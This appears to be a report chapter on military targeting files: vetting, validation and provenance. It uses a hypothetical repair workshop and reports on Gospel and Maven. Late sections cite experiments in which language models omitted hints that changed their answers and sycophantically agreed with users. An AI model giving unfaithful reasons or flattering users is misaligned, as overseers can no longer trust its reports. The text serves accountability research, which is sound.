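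Despite its name, the "date of last information" is the date on which somebody created or revised the remark. If an analyst writes up the workshop today from the nine-month-old image, the remark will carry today's date. The source entry may give the date of the image, but a board member who reads only the summary would think the information was new.

Even the sample files are unreliable on such points. One remark dated 26 February 2012 records a validation that took place on 12 July of that year. In the file for the relay centre, one entry puts the site about 37 kilometres west-northwest of a city, and another puts it 32.7 kilometres north-northeast of the same city. These errors are harmless in a teaching example, but in a real file the conflicting locations would leave the identity of the target in doubt.

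The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow target graphics in deliberate planning to go five years before revalidation, unless another rule or an operational need sets a shorter time. In a crisis, the staff must revalidate every relevant graphic as quickly as possible before operations begin. The five-year limit suits a plan that may never lead to war, but it becomes dangerous when planning turns to fighting and many old graphics need checking at once. In the sample vetting record for the relay centre, from April 2012, an agency comments on a July 2008 graphic that still labels a recreation area "unidentified".

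A stricter rule applies to function. Each command sets a currency requirement, based on a cut-off date for intelligence, and the functional characterisation of every listed target must rest on information that meets it. A target whose information is too old comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again. The protection depends on the limit the command chooses. With a 30-day limit, one telephone call would keep the workshop's characterisation current, although the newest image would be far out of date.

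The remark for intelligence gaps, which the instruction explains as "What We Don't Know", is optional for vetting. For the workshop, it would cover whether armoured vehicles still arrive there, how many working vehicles the brigade has and who else could repair them. A staff that uses AI summaries has particular reason to make this entry compulsory, because a summary can read smoothly without mentioning that a fact is unknown, and the analyst then has to notice the omission.

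### Vetting

Before the agencies see a file, someone other than its author should review it against the intermediate-stage standards. If the file passes, the workshop goes on a list of candidate targets and the command can ask for vetting. Four agencies routinely vote: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works on imagery and maps, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The command may invite others, and if the target lies in another joint force's area, that force votes too.

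The agencies review nine elements of the file, including the description, the functional characterisation, the significance, the expectation statement and the sources. Each agency votes on whether the characterisation is accurate, as far as its own kind of intelligence allows. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree and give reasons, or abstain if it lacks relevant information or expertise. The staff may not change the intelligence in the file during the session. If an agency doesn't reply, the staff may not count this as an abstention and must tell the person who validates the target that the vote is missing.

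This procedure tests identity, function and contribution reasonably well. It does little to test benefit, because the agencies vote on what the target does for the enemy, and the instruction leaves any concerns about engaging it to validation. The expectation statement is one of the nine elements, but the agencies look at its account of the effect on the enemy's system, and they may know nothing about the planned river crossing.

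Concurring votes can also look like more evidence than they are. For the workshop, the imagery agency might agree that the building matches the picture from nine months ago, the National Security Agency might agree that the call mentions it, and the other two might abstain. The file would then show two votes in favour and none against. Those votes would confirm that the staff had read the old image and the call correctly, but they would add no information about the workshop.

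Vetting is optional, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that skipping it may significantly increase the commander's operational risk. Military units, personnel and equipment that clearly perform a military function by their nature and purpose need neither vetting nor intermediate development. The workshop should go through vetting because it may be dual-use.

Time is the usual obstacle to vetting. Agencies normally have 10 working days to respond, or 48 hours if the request is expedited. A request should contain about 20 targets. A command that wants a faster answer or sends a longer list has to justify it, and citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough. A system that produced 200 nominations a week would fill ten such requests in that time. The command would then have to discard most nominations early, wait for responses, or proceed without vetting, and only proceeding without vetting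 would let it act on nominations as fast as the system produced them.

### Validation

All candidate targets go through validation, including those that skipped vetting. The commander may delegate the decision to a general or admiral, and the legal adviser can recommend restrictions on the attack. The target's function must be linked to the commander's objectives, so validation is the first stage at which anyone formally compares the file with the attacker's plans.

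However, "validated" can mean two things. A target can first be validated for planning, which puts it on the joint target list or on a restricted list with conditions attached. It can later be validated for engagement, when the commander approves the prioritised list for operations. The instruction describes the two planning lists together as a menu of targets with "some military significance" in a plan. That is a much lower standard than a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, and a planning list may be years old when the fighting starts. A file that records the workshop as "validated" therefore needs to include the purpose and date of the validation.

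The validation record gives few reasons for the decision. It lists the target's identifier, the forum, the date, the command, the person who decided and the list the target went on. A separate justification remark covers movements on and off lists, but the two samples are a single line each, one referring to the approval of a plan and the other to a man's death. Someone reviewing the workshop later could find out who approved it and when, but not which advantage that person had accepted. Adding a sentence to the validation remark, such as "accepted on the basis of the expected shortage of vehicles at the crossing", would fill the gap with almost no extra work.

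### NATO's definition of a target

NATO's doctrine, AJP-3.9, defines a target more broadly than the American definition, which requires the target to perform a function for the adversary. For NATO, a target can be any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create a specific physical or psychological effect, including effects on attitudes and behaviour.

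The difference matters when staffs from several countries share a file. The American label at least implies some claim about contribution. The NATO label implies only that someone could create an effect, so a town's population could be a target for a leaflet campaign. NATO's warning that a "target" is not necessarily lawful to attack makes sense given so broad a definition. A target that an AI system nominates under NATO's definition would need a separate case for contribution before anyone could treat it as a candidate for a strike. Neither definition includes a benefit to the attacker.

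The allies do not agree on all the legal terms. The United States has entered a reservation to AJP-3.9's definition of distinction, the rule that separates military from civilian objects. A partner may also be unable to see the reports behind an American file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that sources are especially important in coalition plans, because disclosure officers need them to decide what they can release. An ally whose officers take part in the decision has its own duty of verification, and those officers can verify little from a summary without sources.

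### Two expectation statements for the workshop

An analyst in a hurry might write this for the workshop:

> Losing this facility would severely degrade the enemy's ability to repair armoured vehicles, with a high impact on its ground forces. The facility would need several months to recover. Its loss would give the joint force a significant military and political advantage before the coming offensive. The enemy would probably try to repair its vehicles elsewhere.

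The statement answers all five questions, so it would pass a check for completeness, but it fails as evidence because nobody could test any of it. The same words could go in the file of every repair shop in the country. The statement describes the advantage as "significant" without identifying it, and the political part does not count as military advantage. The months of recovery refer to the building, and the last sentence undermines that estimate, because the enemy loses little if the fitters carry on in another shed. The text also omits that the newest picture is nine months old.

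A sound statement from the same evidence is longer and less confident:

1. **Effect.** The workshop reportedly repairs about 12 armoured vehicles a week for the brigade on the river line. If this work stopped today and nobody took it over, the brigade would have about 17 fewer repaired vehicles when the crossing starts in 10 days.
2. **Degree.** Unknown. The staff have no current count of the brigade's working vehicles and cannot say whether 17 is a tenth of its strength or a third.
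3. **Recovery.** The building would take months to replace, but repairs could resume wherever the fitters found lifting gear. If that took four days, the shortage would be about seven vehicles.
4. **Military advantage.** Fewer armoured vehicles could counter-attack the troops who cross first. The staff claim no advantage beyond the crossing, and would reassess if the commander postponed it. The attacker would lose a workshop that it might want to use afterwards.
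5. **Reaction.** The brigade would probably move the work or tow vehicles to the rear. Nobody has yet looked for other sites.

This statement is based on one nine-month-old image and one three-week-old intercepted call. Confidence that repairs continue today is low. The statement lapses if a new image shows that the military work has stopped.

The workshop repairs twelve vehicles a week, or about 1.7 a day. The shortage at the crossing is that rate multiplied by the number of days without repairs, counted from the strike until the crossing or until the enemy resumes repairs elsewhere, whichever comes first. Ten days gives 17 vehicles and four days gives seven. The calculation assumes a steady rate and leaves out any vehicles inside the workshop when the bomb falls, because without a recent image the staff do not know whether there are any.

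The same calculation shows how much advantage would be lost by waiting to check the target. Routine vetting takes 10 working days and would finish after the crossing. Expedited vetting takes two days and would reduce the largest possible shortage from 17 vehicles to about 14. If the enemy can resume repairs in four days, a strike today and a strike on the sixth day would both deprive the brigade of about seven vehicles. Waiting would then lose no advantage for most of the period, so the attacker would have time to get a new image.

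A sound statement shows the board which facts the case depends on, but it does not make the workshop a military objective. The most important fact here is the rate of 12 vehicles a week, because every estimate of the shortage is a multiple of it. So far the figure appears only in the AI system's draft, and the staff do not know whether it came from the call, another report or the software itself.

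## Recording what the AI system contributed

A record of the AI system's part in the nomination would have shown within minutes where the figure of 12 vehicles a week came from. What such a record should contain depends on what these systems produce. Enough has been reported about two that deal with buildings and other objects, Israel's Gospel and the American Maven Smart System, to give some idea of their output.

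### Gospel

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The Israeli army described it on its website in November 2023, in an article about its targeting directorate. The army said the system uses AI to extract recent intelligence quickly and gives a recommendation to a human researcher, with the goal that the recommendation completely match the researcher's own identification. Later that month, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with current and former intelligence officers, that the system also recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived.

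Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, places Gospel among the systems that draw inferences from data to classify people or objects. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the systems the Israeli army has reportedly used since October 2023 increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, which can push people out of legally significant decisions.

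The army has therefore confirmed that Gospel makes recommendations and that people review them. Neither its account nor Abraham's establishes whether a recommendation comes with a score, which sources it draws on, or whether it gives a reason why an attack would help. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell which of the five propositions a recommendation supports.

A complete match is also a weak test, because a researcher who sees the recommendations first can achieve one by accepting them all. Agreement is useful evidence if the researcher identifies the building before seeing the recommendation.

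### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is software that the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, published interviews and unpublished Palantir papers. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box round possible targets in satellite or drone pictures, and analysts check the labels. A user can then choose a target and see a ranked list of the forces available to strike it. Users can also ask questions in ordinary English and work with uploaded documents through a language model, so far Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said such models can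 also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time.

American officials have confirmed AI's role in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said on 11 March 2026 that AI tools helped his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described going from identifying a target to a course of action within one system. In the remarks Klare quotes, neither man mentioned a ranking of targets or a legal argument. According to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

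The claims about ranking and legal drafting come from the press. According to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), three people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that it helped to provide targeting and "target prioritisation" in Iran. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, while the Guardian reported that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Military Times went further than either newspaper, reporting that Claude itself ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but it named no source for this.

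By contrast, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, that Claude does not directly recommend targets. It helps connect Maven's other modules and serves as a sophisticated interface, while Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that military AI currently helps mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites in Iran probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades.

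The evidence for target ranking is weaker than the number of outlets reporting it suggests. The News International, The Decoder and Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* all relay the same Post report. Klare repeats the ranking claim without attributing it, and Human Rights Watch cites Klare for its own account of Maven. The claim seems to come from a few unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a second report, from The Wall Street Journal, but the quoted passage covers target identification and intelligence assessments, not ranking.

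Detection, the fusing of sources and the ranking of strike forces are well documented. Target ranking is plausible but depends on anonymous testimony. The evidence that Maven drafts legal justifications is weak. Evaluating legal grounds is a different function, since a program could check a site against a list of protected buildings without writing anything. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike by 23 October 2026, so no official finding on AI's part in that strike was available.

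### What a score, a rank and a draft can prove

Suppose the software that nominated the workshop gave it a score of 0.87 for the label "vehicle repair site". Like the 0.93 for the trucks in the yard, this score measures only resemblance to training examples, which here are repair sites that probably have wide doors, a large yard and heavy vehicles. It supports the proposition about identity. It also gives a little support on function, because a building that looks like a repair shop usually is one, although a shop that repairs only tractors would look the same from above. The score is not evidence of contribution, impairment or benefit. Testing is needed to show whether labels scored 0.87 are right 87 times in 100.

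A rank contains less information than a score because it gives only an object's place relative to others. The workshop ranked 14th of 200. If the list includes only five objects whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage, 14th place in a perfect ranking falls outside that group. If it includes none, one object still ranks first. A rank of 14th can show that an object qualifies only if somebody already knows that at least 14 objects on the list do and that the ranking sorts by exactly that quality. A low rank doesn't rule an object out either, since if all 200 were working missile launchers, the last would probably qualify too.

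Target rankings rarely depend on a single quality. Software might, for example, average scores for certainty of identity, importance to the enemy and ease of attack. A workshop that scores 0.87, 0.40 and 0.95 averages 0.74, while a buried command post that scores 0.60, 0.95 and 0.40 averages 0.65. The workshop ranks higher because it is easier to recognise and hit, although losing the command post would hurt the enemy far more.

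A target's rank can also rise without any new evidence about it. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If the attacker destroys ten of the 13 objects above the workshop and removes 130 of those below it from the list, the workshop moves from 14th of 200 to fourth of 60. An officer who sees only the second list might think the case for attacking the workshop had grown stronger.

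Of the AI system's outputs, the drafted justification looks the most like evidence but adds the least information. Each sentence in it may restate an input, infer something from several inputs, or have no basis in them. For a restatement, the evidence is the original report. An inference is an argument a reader can check against the reports. A sentence with no basis should be deleted. None of these sentences gives the staff a new observation of the workshop. The draft's opinion that the building "meets the requirements of Article 52(2)" is a legal conclusion that the validating officer has to reach himself.

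Supporters of these tools can fairly point out that a language model may find a connection nobody had seen, as in Batir's example of patterns across thousands of detections. If a model found that army recovery vehicles visited the workshop every Tuesday for two months, that would be valuable. But the detections would be the evidence, and the file should list them so that an analyst can confirm the dates. Whether the reasons in a draft are the ones that led the software to nominate the building is a separate question about the faithfulness of explanations.

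### The AI record, field by field

The record should let a stranger reconstruct what the staff had in front of them. For the workshop it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the workshop | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Nominated the building. No analyst had proposed it for this operation | Did the case begin with a person or with software? |
| Model and version | Image detector 4.2, ranking tool 2.0, language model (release date and settings attached) | Which test results apply, and can anyone repeat the run? |
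| Inputs, with source and date | Image, nine months old. Intercepted call, three weeks old. Database entry, six years old. Map label, copied from the database entry | How old is the evidence, and how much of it is independent? |
| Label, score and threshold | "Vehicle repair site", 0.87, with a threshold of 0.80 | What did the software recognise, and how close was it to leaving the building out? |
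| Rank and list length | 14 of 200, by certainty, importance and ease of attack. Full list attached | What did the software compare the workshop with, and on what basis? |
| Prompt and draft text | "Summarise the military value of this site." Full draft attached | Did the request steer the answer, and which sentences have a source? |
| Human changes | Analyst deleted "repair hub" and marked "12 a week" as unsourced. Review took 25 minutes | Did anybody test the output? |
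| Signatures | Analyst, for identity and function. Targeting officer, for the expectation statement. Validating officer has not signed | Who accepted which proposition, and when? |

The first entry matters because the same platform can discover a target or merely display one. If Albergotti is right about the fixed sites in Iran, a file that credits "Maven" with such a target may not show that analysts listed it years earlier. An investigator would then look for a fault in the software when the error was in the analysts' list.

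"Maven" would also be too vague for the second field. The platform combines image detectors, a ranking algorithm and a language model, and any of them can change. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS found it unclear which companies' models would become available in Maven. Two drafts written a few months apart could therefore come from different models, and a test of one model would be poor evidence about the other.

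The threshold shows a reviewer how selective the software was. A commander who lowers it from 0.80 to 0.60 gets a longer list with more mistakes, but the workshop's score stays the same. An investigator will want to know if someone lowered the threshold the day before a strike because the staff had run short of targets.

The staff should save both the prompt and the draft, because a language model can produce different text from the same prompt. The prompt matters because staff who write "summarise the military value of this site" are requesting only reasons in favour. It would be better to also request signs of civilian use and facts missing from the sources. If the staff used the one-sided prompt, a lack of counter-arguments in the draft is not evidence that none exist. The staff should also save the ranked list, which the software may replace within a few minutes.

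Changes and rejections are the best evidence that a person did more than accept the system's result. +972 Magazine reported that officers using Lavender, the Israeli system that lists people as potential targets, spent about 20 seconds on each name and often confirmed only that the target was male. A long review proves little by itself, because an analyst can leave a screen open without reading it, but 20 seconds is too short to check anything about a workshop. Rejected nominations belong in the archive too. If analysts rejected 60 of the 200 nominations and gave reasons, their approval of the workshop means more than if they rejected none.

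An electronic approval, like the American validation remark, does not show what the signatory accepted. A log entry may record that an account pressed "approve" at 14:05, but not whether its holder was vouching for the coordinates or for the whole case. Similarly, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical protocols can establish that someone authorised a software agent to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the authority was valid. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command quoted in Military Times, said that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately answer for a strike. If each proposition is signed separately, an investigator can see what that commander relied on.

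### One old entry that looks like four sources

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what anyone did to it. For the workshop, it finally explains the 12 vehicles a week. Six years ago an analyst entered the building in the attacker's target database as a vehicle repair shop that the enemy army was renting, with a capacity of up to 12 vehicles a week. The entry did not mention armoured vehicles. It then spread in four steps:

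1. A program that makes map layers copied the entry, so that the building appeared on staff maps as "military vehicle repair".
2. Nine months ago an imagery analyst examined the newest satellite picture, saw a large shed and some heavy vehicles, and took the phrase "known repair facility" from the map.
3. The scoring software used the map label as an input alongside the picture, which raised the score.
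4. The language model received the database entry, the map label, the image report and the intercepted call. Its draft described four sources that agreed.

Only three of these items contain an observation of their own. The picture shows a shed and vehicles. In the call, a soldier tells his brother that his vehicle is at the workshop and will be back on Friday. The old entry is the only source for the number, and the draft turned its capacity into a weekly output and its "vehicles" into "armoured vehicles". No current evidence therefore supports the estimate that the brigade would go without 17 vehicles at the crossing. The targeting officer has to find some or withdraw the estimate.

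Counting the same report more than once can distort a judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a one-in-five chance that the workshop does army repairs, which is odds of 1 to 4. He thinks a report of such repairs is four times as likely to appear if they are happening as if they are not, so each independent report multiplies the odds by four. Three independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If the database entry, the map label and the image report are really one report, the odds rise only to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If that entry is six years old, and only one and a half times as likely to exist if repairs are still going on as if they are not, the chance is about 27 per cent. Treating repeated reports as independent is an easy mistake to make with real files.

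To show when several items repeat the same observation, each item needs an identifier, the date of the observation (not of the report), and a list of the items its author or program drew on. The sources entry in the American target file has an originator and a date but no such list. With the list, an analyst can trace each item back to the original pictures, calls or witnesses and count them. The count doesn't prove that the observations are right, and two analysts can still misread the same photograph, but it prevents copies from being mistaken for confirmation.

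The state of real target databases makes this kind of tracing necessary. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation of MIDB, the main American target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An entry can therefore be corrected in one system while maps, lists and drafts still use the old version from another, as happened before the strike at Minab. Provenance records also help here, because they show which later items depend on an entry that has since been corrected.

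### What official texts demand

Governments have promised traceable military AI for years, in texts that differ in what they cover.

| Text | What it asks for | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI ethical principles (2020) | Staff who understand the technology, and methods, data sources and documentation open to audit | The United States defence department |
| NATO's AI strategy (2021) | Applications that people can understand, with review methods, sources and procedures that support this | NATO members |
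| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI (2023) | Data sources, design procedures and documentation that defence personnel can audit | Endorsing states, including the United States |
| Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Dependable AI throughout a system's life, under principles that include understanding of its outputs | The British Ministry of Defence |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | Talks in Geneva in June 2026 | UN members, without binding them |
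| REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) | Audit trails and documentation across the life cycle | Endorsing states |

The first three texts mainly concern how developers build a system and how well its users understand it. "Data sources" there most naturally means the data behind the model. A force could document its image detector perfectly, satisfy all three texts and still have no record of the detector's output about the workshop. The British principle comes closer because it covers understanding outputs, but it does not cover keeping them.

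REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The outcome document of its 2026 meeting in A Coruña, REAIM (2026), comes closest to the record described above. It calls for states to maintain audit trails and mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning lessons, to strengthen traceability, explainability and oversight. An audit trail normally records events in order, so a nomination and its approval would belong in one. The document also calls for states to protect data against manipulation and to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, which would support the fields for inputs and model version. But it does not list fields, and it is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

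The states whose systems have drawn the most attention did not sign the joint declaration on military AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not Israel.

The Pentagon's current requirements are less clear. Human Rights Watch cites the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, among those that treat AI adoption as an imperative. A new strategy does not automatically cancel the 2020 principles, but anyone who relies on them should check whether the department still applies them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the department demanded a contract that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude. That demand concerned how the military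 could use the model. A right to complete logs would need a separate clause.

Human Rights Watch criticises the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have. It wants traceability required for every system, and a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until that and other conditions are met. The criticism of the wording is fair with regard to evidence, because nobody could use these texts to judge whether the workshop's file is adequate. The moratorium goes much further, and a government can reject it and still require its staffs to save the list, the prompt and the draft.

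### Obstacles to keeping the record

Several organisations hold parts of the information. For Maven, Palantir integrates the platform, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced image-recognition models, Anthropic supplied the language model, and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains databases. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered oversight of the platform to move to its chief digital and AI office. A commander who wants the full history of one nomination may have to ask four or five organisations, one of which may no longer have a contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch. An armed force should therefore secure access to the logs before it signs a contract. The contract should give it its own copy in a format it can read without the vendor's software, and require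 notice whenever a model changes.

Companies may object that prompts and settings reveal trade secrets. This is a reason to restrict who sees the logs, but not to leave them with the vendor, because the armed force must be able to investigate its own attacks.

Classification complicates this record because the source of a fact is often more secret than the fact itself. Saying that a repair shop exists gives little away, but saying that the information came from a call between two brothers reveals which telephone the attacker is listening to. A practical answer is to split the record into two layers. The layer with the lower classification would give each source's number, type, date and links to other sources, and the layer with the higher classification would hold the contents. A legal adviser without access to the call could still see that the file contains one call, three weeks old, and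 that three of the four sources on the shop's function share an origin.

Storage space is a weak excuse for not keeping these records. Klare cites a White House statement that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. If the text fields for one target took up 20 kilobytes, the records for all of them would need about 260 megabytes, which fits on an old memory stick. Images and video are far bigger, but a staff that already archives them can store a link and a guarantee that nobody will delete the original. Adding rejected nominations and complete lists would multiply the total several times, but it would still be small.

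A more serious objection is that keeping the record takes time. CSIS reports that in exercises, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Suppose such a cell has to process 1,000 targets in a day, the number that American forces struck in the first 24 hours against Iran. Twenty people working 12 hours each provide 240 hours of work. Filling in the record by hand at ten minutes a target would take 167 of those hours. Software can save the versions, inputs, scores, thresholds, ranks, prompts and drafts as it produces them, leaving the analyst to record changes and reasons and to sign. At three minutes a target, that would take 50 hours, still about a fifth of the day's work.

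Some officers will regard even that as too much in a fast campaign, and they have a point about targets that appear suddenly. The objection is weaker for fixed sites, because a staff that has had a building on its list for years has had time to write down why. Human Rights Watch argues further that a force that chooses to attack at high speed cannot use lack of time to excuse precautions it did not take. Armed forces may dispute how far that goes, since the law requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. But three minutes is a small part of the time needed to check the workshop properly, so a staff that cannot spare them has probably not done that check.

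## Judging the explanations that AI systems give

A system's saved scores and drafts do not show why it produced them, so many systems add an explanation, such as a coloured patch on a photograph or a paragraph of reasons. A reviewer has to work out which of the five propositions the explanation bears on and whether it reflects what the software did.

### Kinds of explanation

| Explanation | What a reviewer might see for the workshop | Propositions it can inform |
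|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | The wide doors and heavy vehicles coloured red on the satellite picture | Identity, and function slightly |
| Feature weights | "Map label: +0.09. Yard: +0.05" | Identity, and function slightly |
| Similar past cases | Pictures of three known repair depots that look alike | Identity, and function slightly |
| What would change the answer | "Without the map label, the score would be 0.78" | Identity and function |
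| Linked sources | The intercepted call, attached to the sentence about repairs | Any that the source covers |
| Text from a language model | A paragraph on how the loss would hurt the brigade | It can discuss all five, but is evidence of none |

One common method of making a heat map, or highlighted picture, calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels that would change it most. Another covers one patch of the picture at a time and reruns the detector. A program calculates feature weights in a similar way, by rerunning the software with inputs altered or missing and dividing the score among the inputs.

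To find similar cases, the software converts every picture into a list of numbers and finds the stored pictures whose numbers are closest to the new picture's. To state what would change the answer, it searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the result. In the table, the map label keeps the workshop above the 0.80 threshold, which is useful to know because the label was copied from a six-year-old database entry.

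None of these four methods can show a military advantage. A satellite picture contains nothing about the attacker's plans or the brigade's needs, so colouring its pixels cannot show how an attack would help. Similar cases don't show this either, because any advantage from attacking a similar depot last year depended on the circumstances at the time.

A linked source can bear on military advantage, such as a report that the brigade is short of vehicles. Some programs find documents first and pass them to the language model, while others look for a matching document after the model has written the sentence. In the second case the model didn't use the source to write the sentence, but a reviewer can still open the source and check whether it supports the claim.

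Weights can also help explain a ranking. Ease of attack accounts for 43 per cent of the workshop's combined score, and importance for only 18 per cent. That explanation is accurate, and it weakens the case for attacking the workshop.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. It can be either without being the other, and a reader can judge only its plausibility by reading it.

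In the workshop's draft, the language model writes the explanation for a result that other programs produced. The image detector and the ranking tool put the building on the list before the language model wrote its paragraph, and the ranking tool never received the intercepted call. If the draft gives the call as a reason for the nomination, the explanation is plausible but cannot be faithful. Kwik and Van Engers, in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that a system of several models can be opaque even if people can interpret each model separately.

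Heat maps can mislead in a different way. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two heat maps explain a program's reading of one photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A reviewer who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring, even though the flute map looks remarkably similar.

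In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the faithfulness of heat maps directly. They replaced an image network's learned settings with random ones and made the maps again. Some popular methods produced much the same maps as before. Such maps reflect the outlines in the photograph and reveal little about the detector.

Faithfulness matters most when staff rely on the system's judgement, or when an investigator wants to know why it made a mistake. It matters less for a claim that a reviewer can check directly. If the intercepted call proves that the fitters repaired an army vehicle, it does so whether or not the software used the call.

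### Experiments on language models' stated reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether this text accurately records how the model reached its conclusion. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. In the cases where the hint had changed the answer, they counted how often the written reasoning mentioned it.

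The hint appeared in the reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more candid one. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them, but a military buyer could repeat the experiment on any model.

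In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a related fault without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did badly on the test with hints, so a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another.

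In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), however, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reworked the hint experiment by making some hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing before it could use them. The written reasoning then almost always showed the use of the hint. Reasoning text is thus more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it, such as a long calculation. But a model can easily use a label on a map, or an officer's remark that the building is probably a repair hub, without mentioning it.

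An officer's remark raises a further problem, because language models tend to agree with their users. Van Turennout's *AI in the battlefield* reports on research by Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute in The Hague into this sycophancy in military assistants. Sycophancy adds to the effect of a one-sided prompt. A simple check is to give two copies of the model the same documents and ask one why the workshop is a good target and the other why it is a bad one. If both replies sound equally sure, their confidence is not evidence of whether the workshop is a good target.

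### Effects on human reviewers

Even a good explanation is useful only if it helps people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether right or wrong.

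Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had a more hopeful result with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested exit easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The two studies are compatible because an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task, and otherwise it may mainly persuade.

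None of the participants in either study were targeting officers, and no lives depended on their answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a headquarters. The maze result is still a reason to prefer linked sources. An analyst can open the intercepted call and read it in a minute, whereas checking whether 0.09 is the right weight for a map label would take a specialist. Wood adds that a short explanation will leave out factors that matter, while a complete one may be too long and technical to use in combat.

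### Tests of language models on targeting law

The most detailed public test concerns which targets language models choose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In every run, one model played all six invented nations over 14 turns. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else kept the same.

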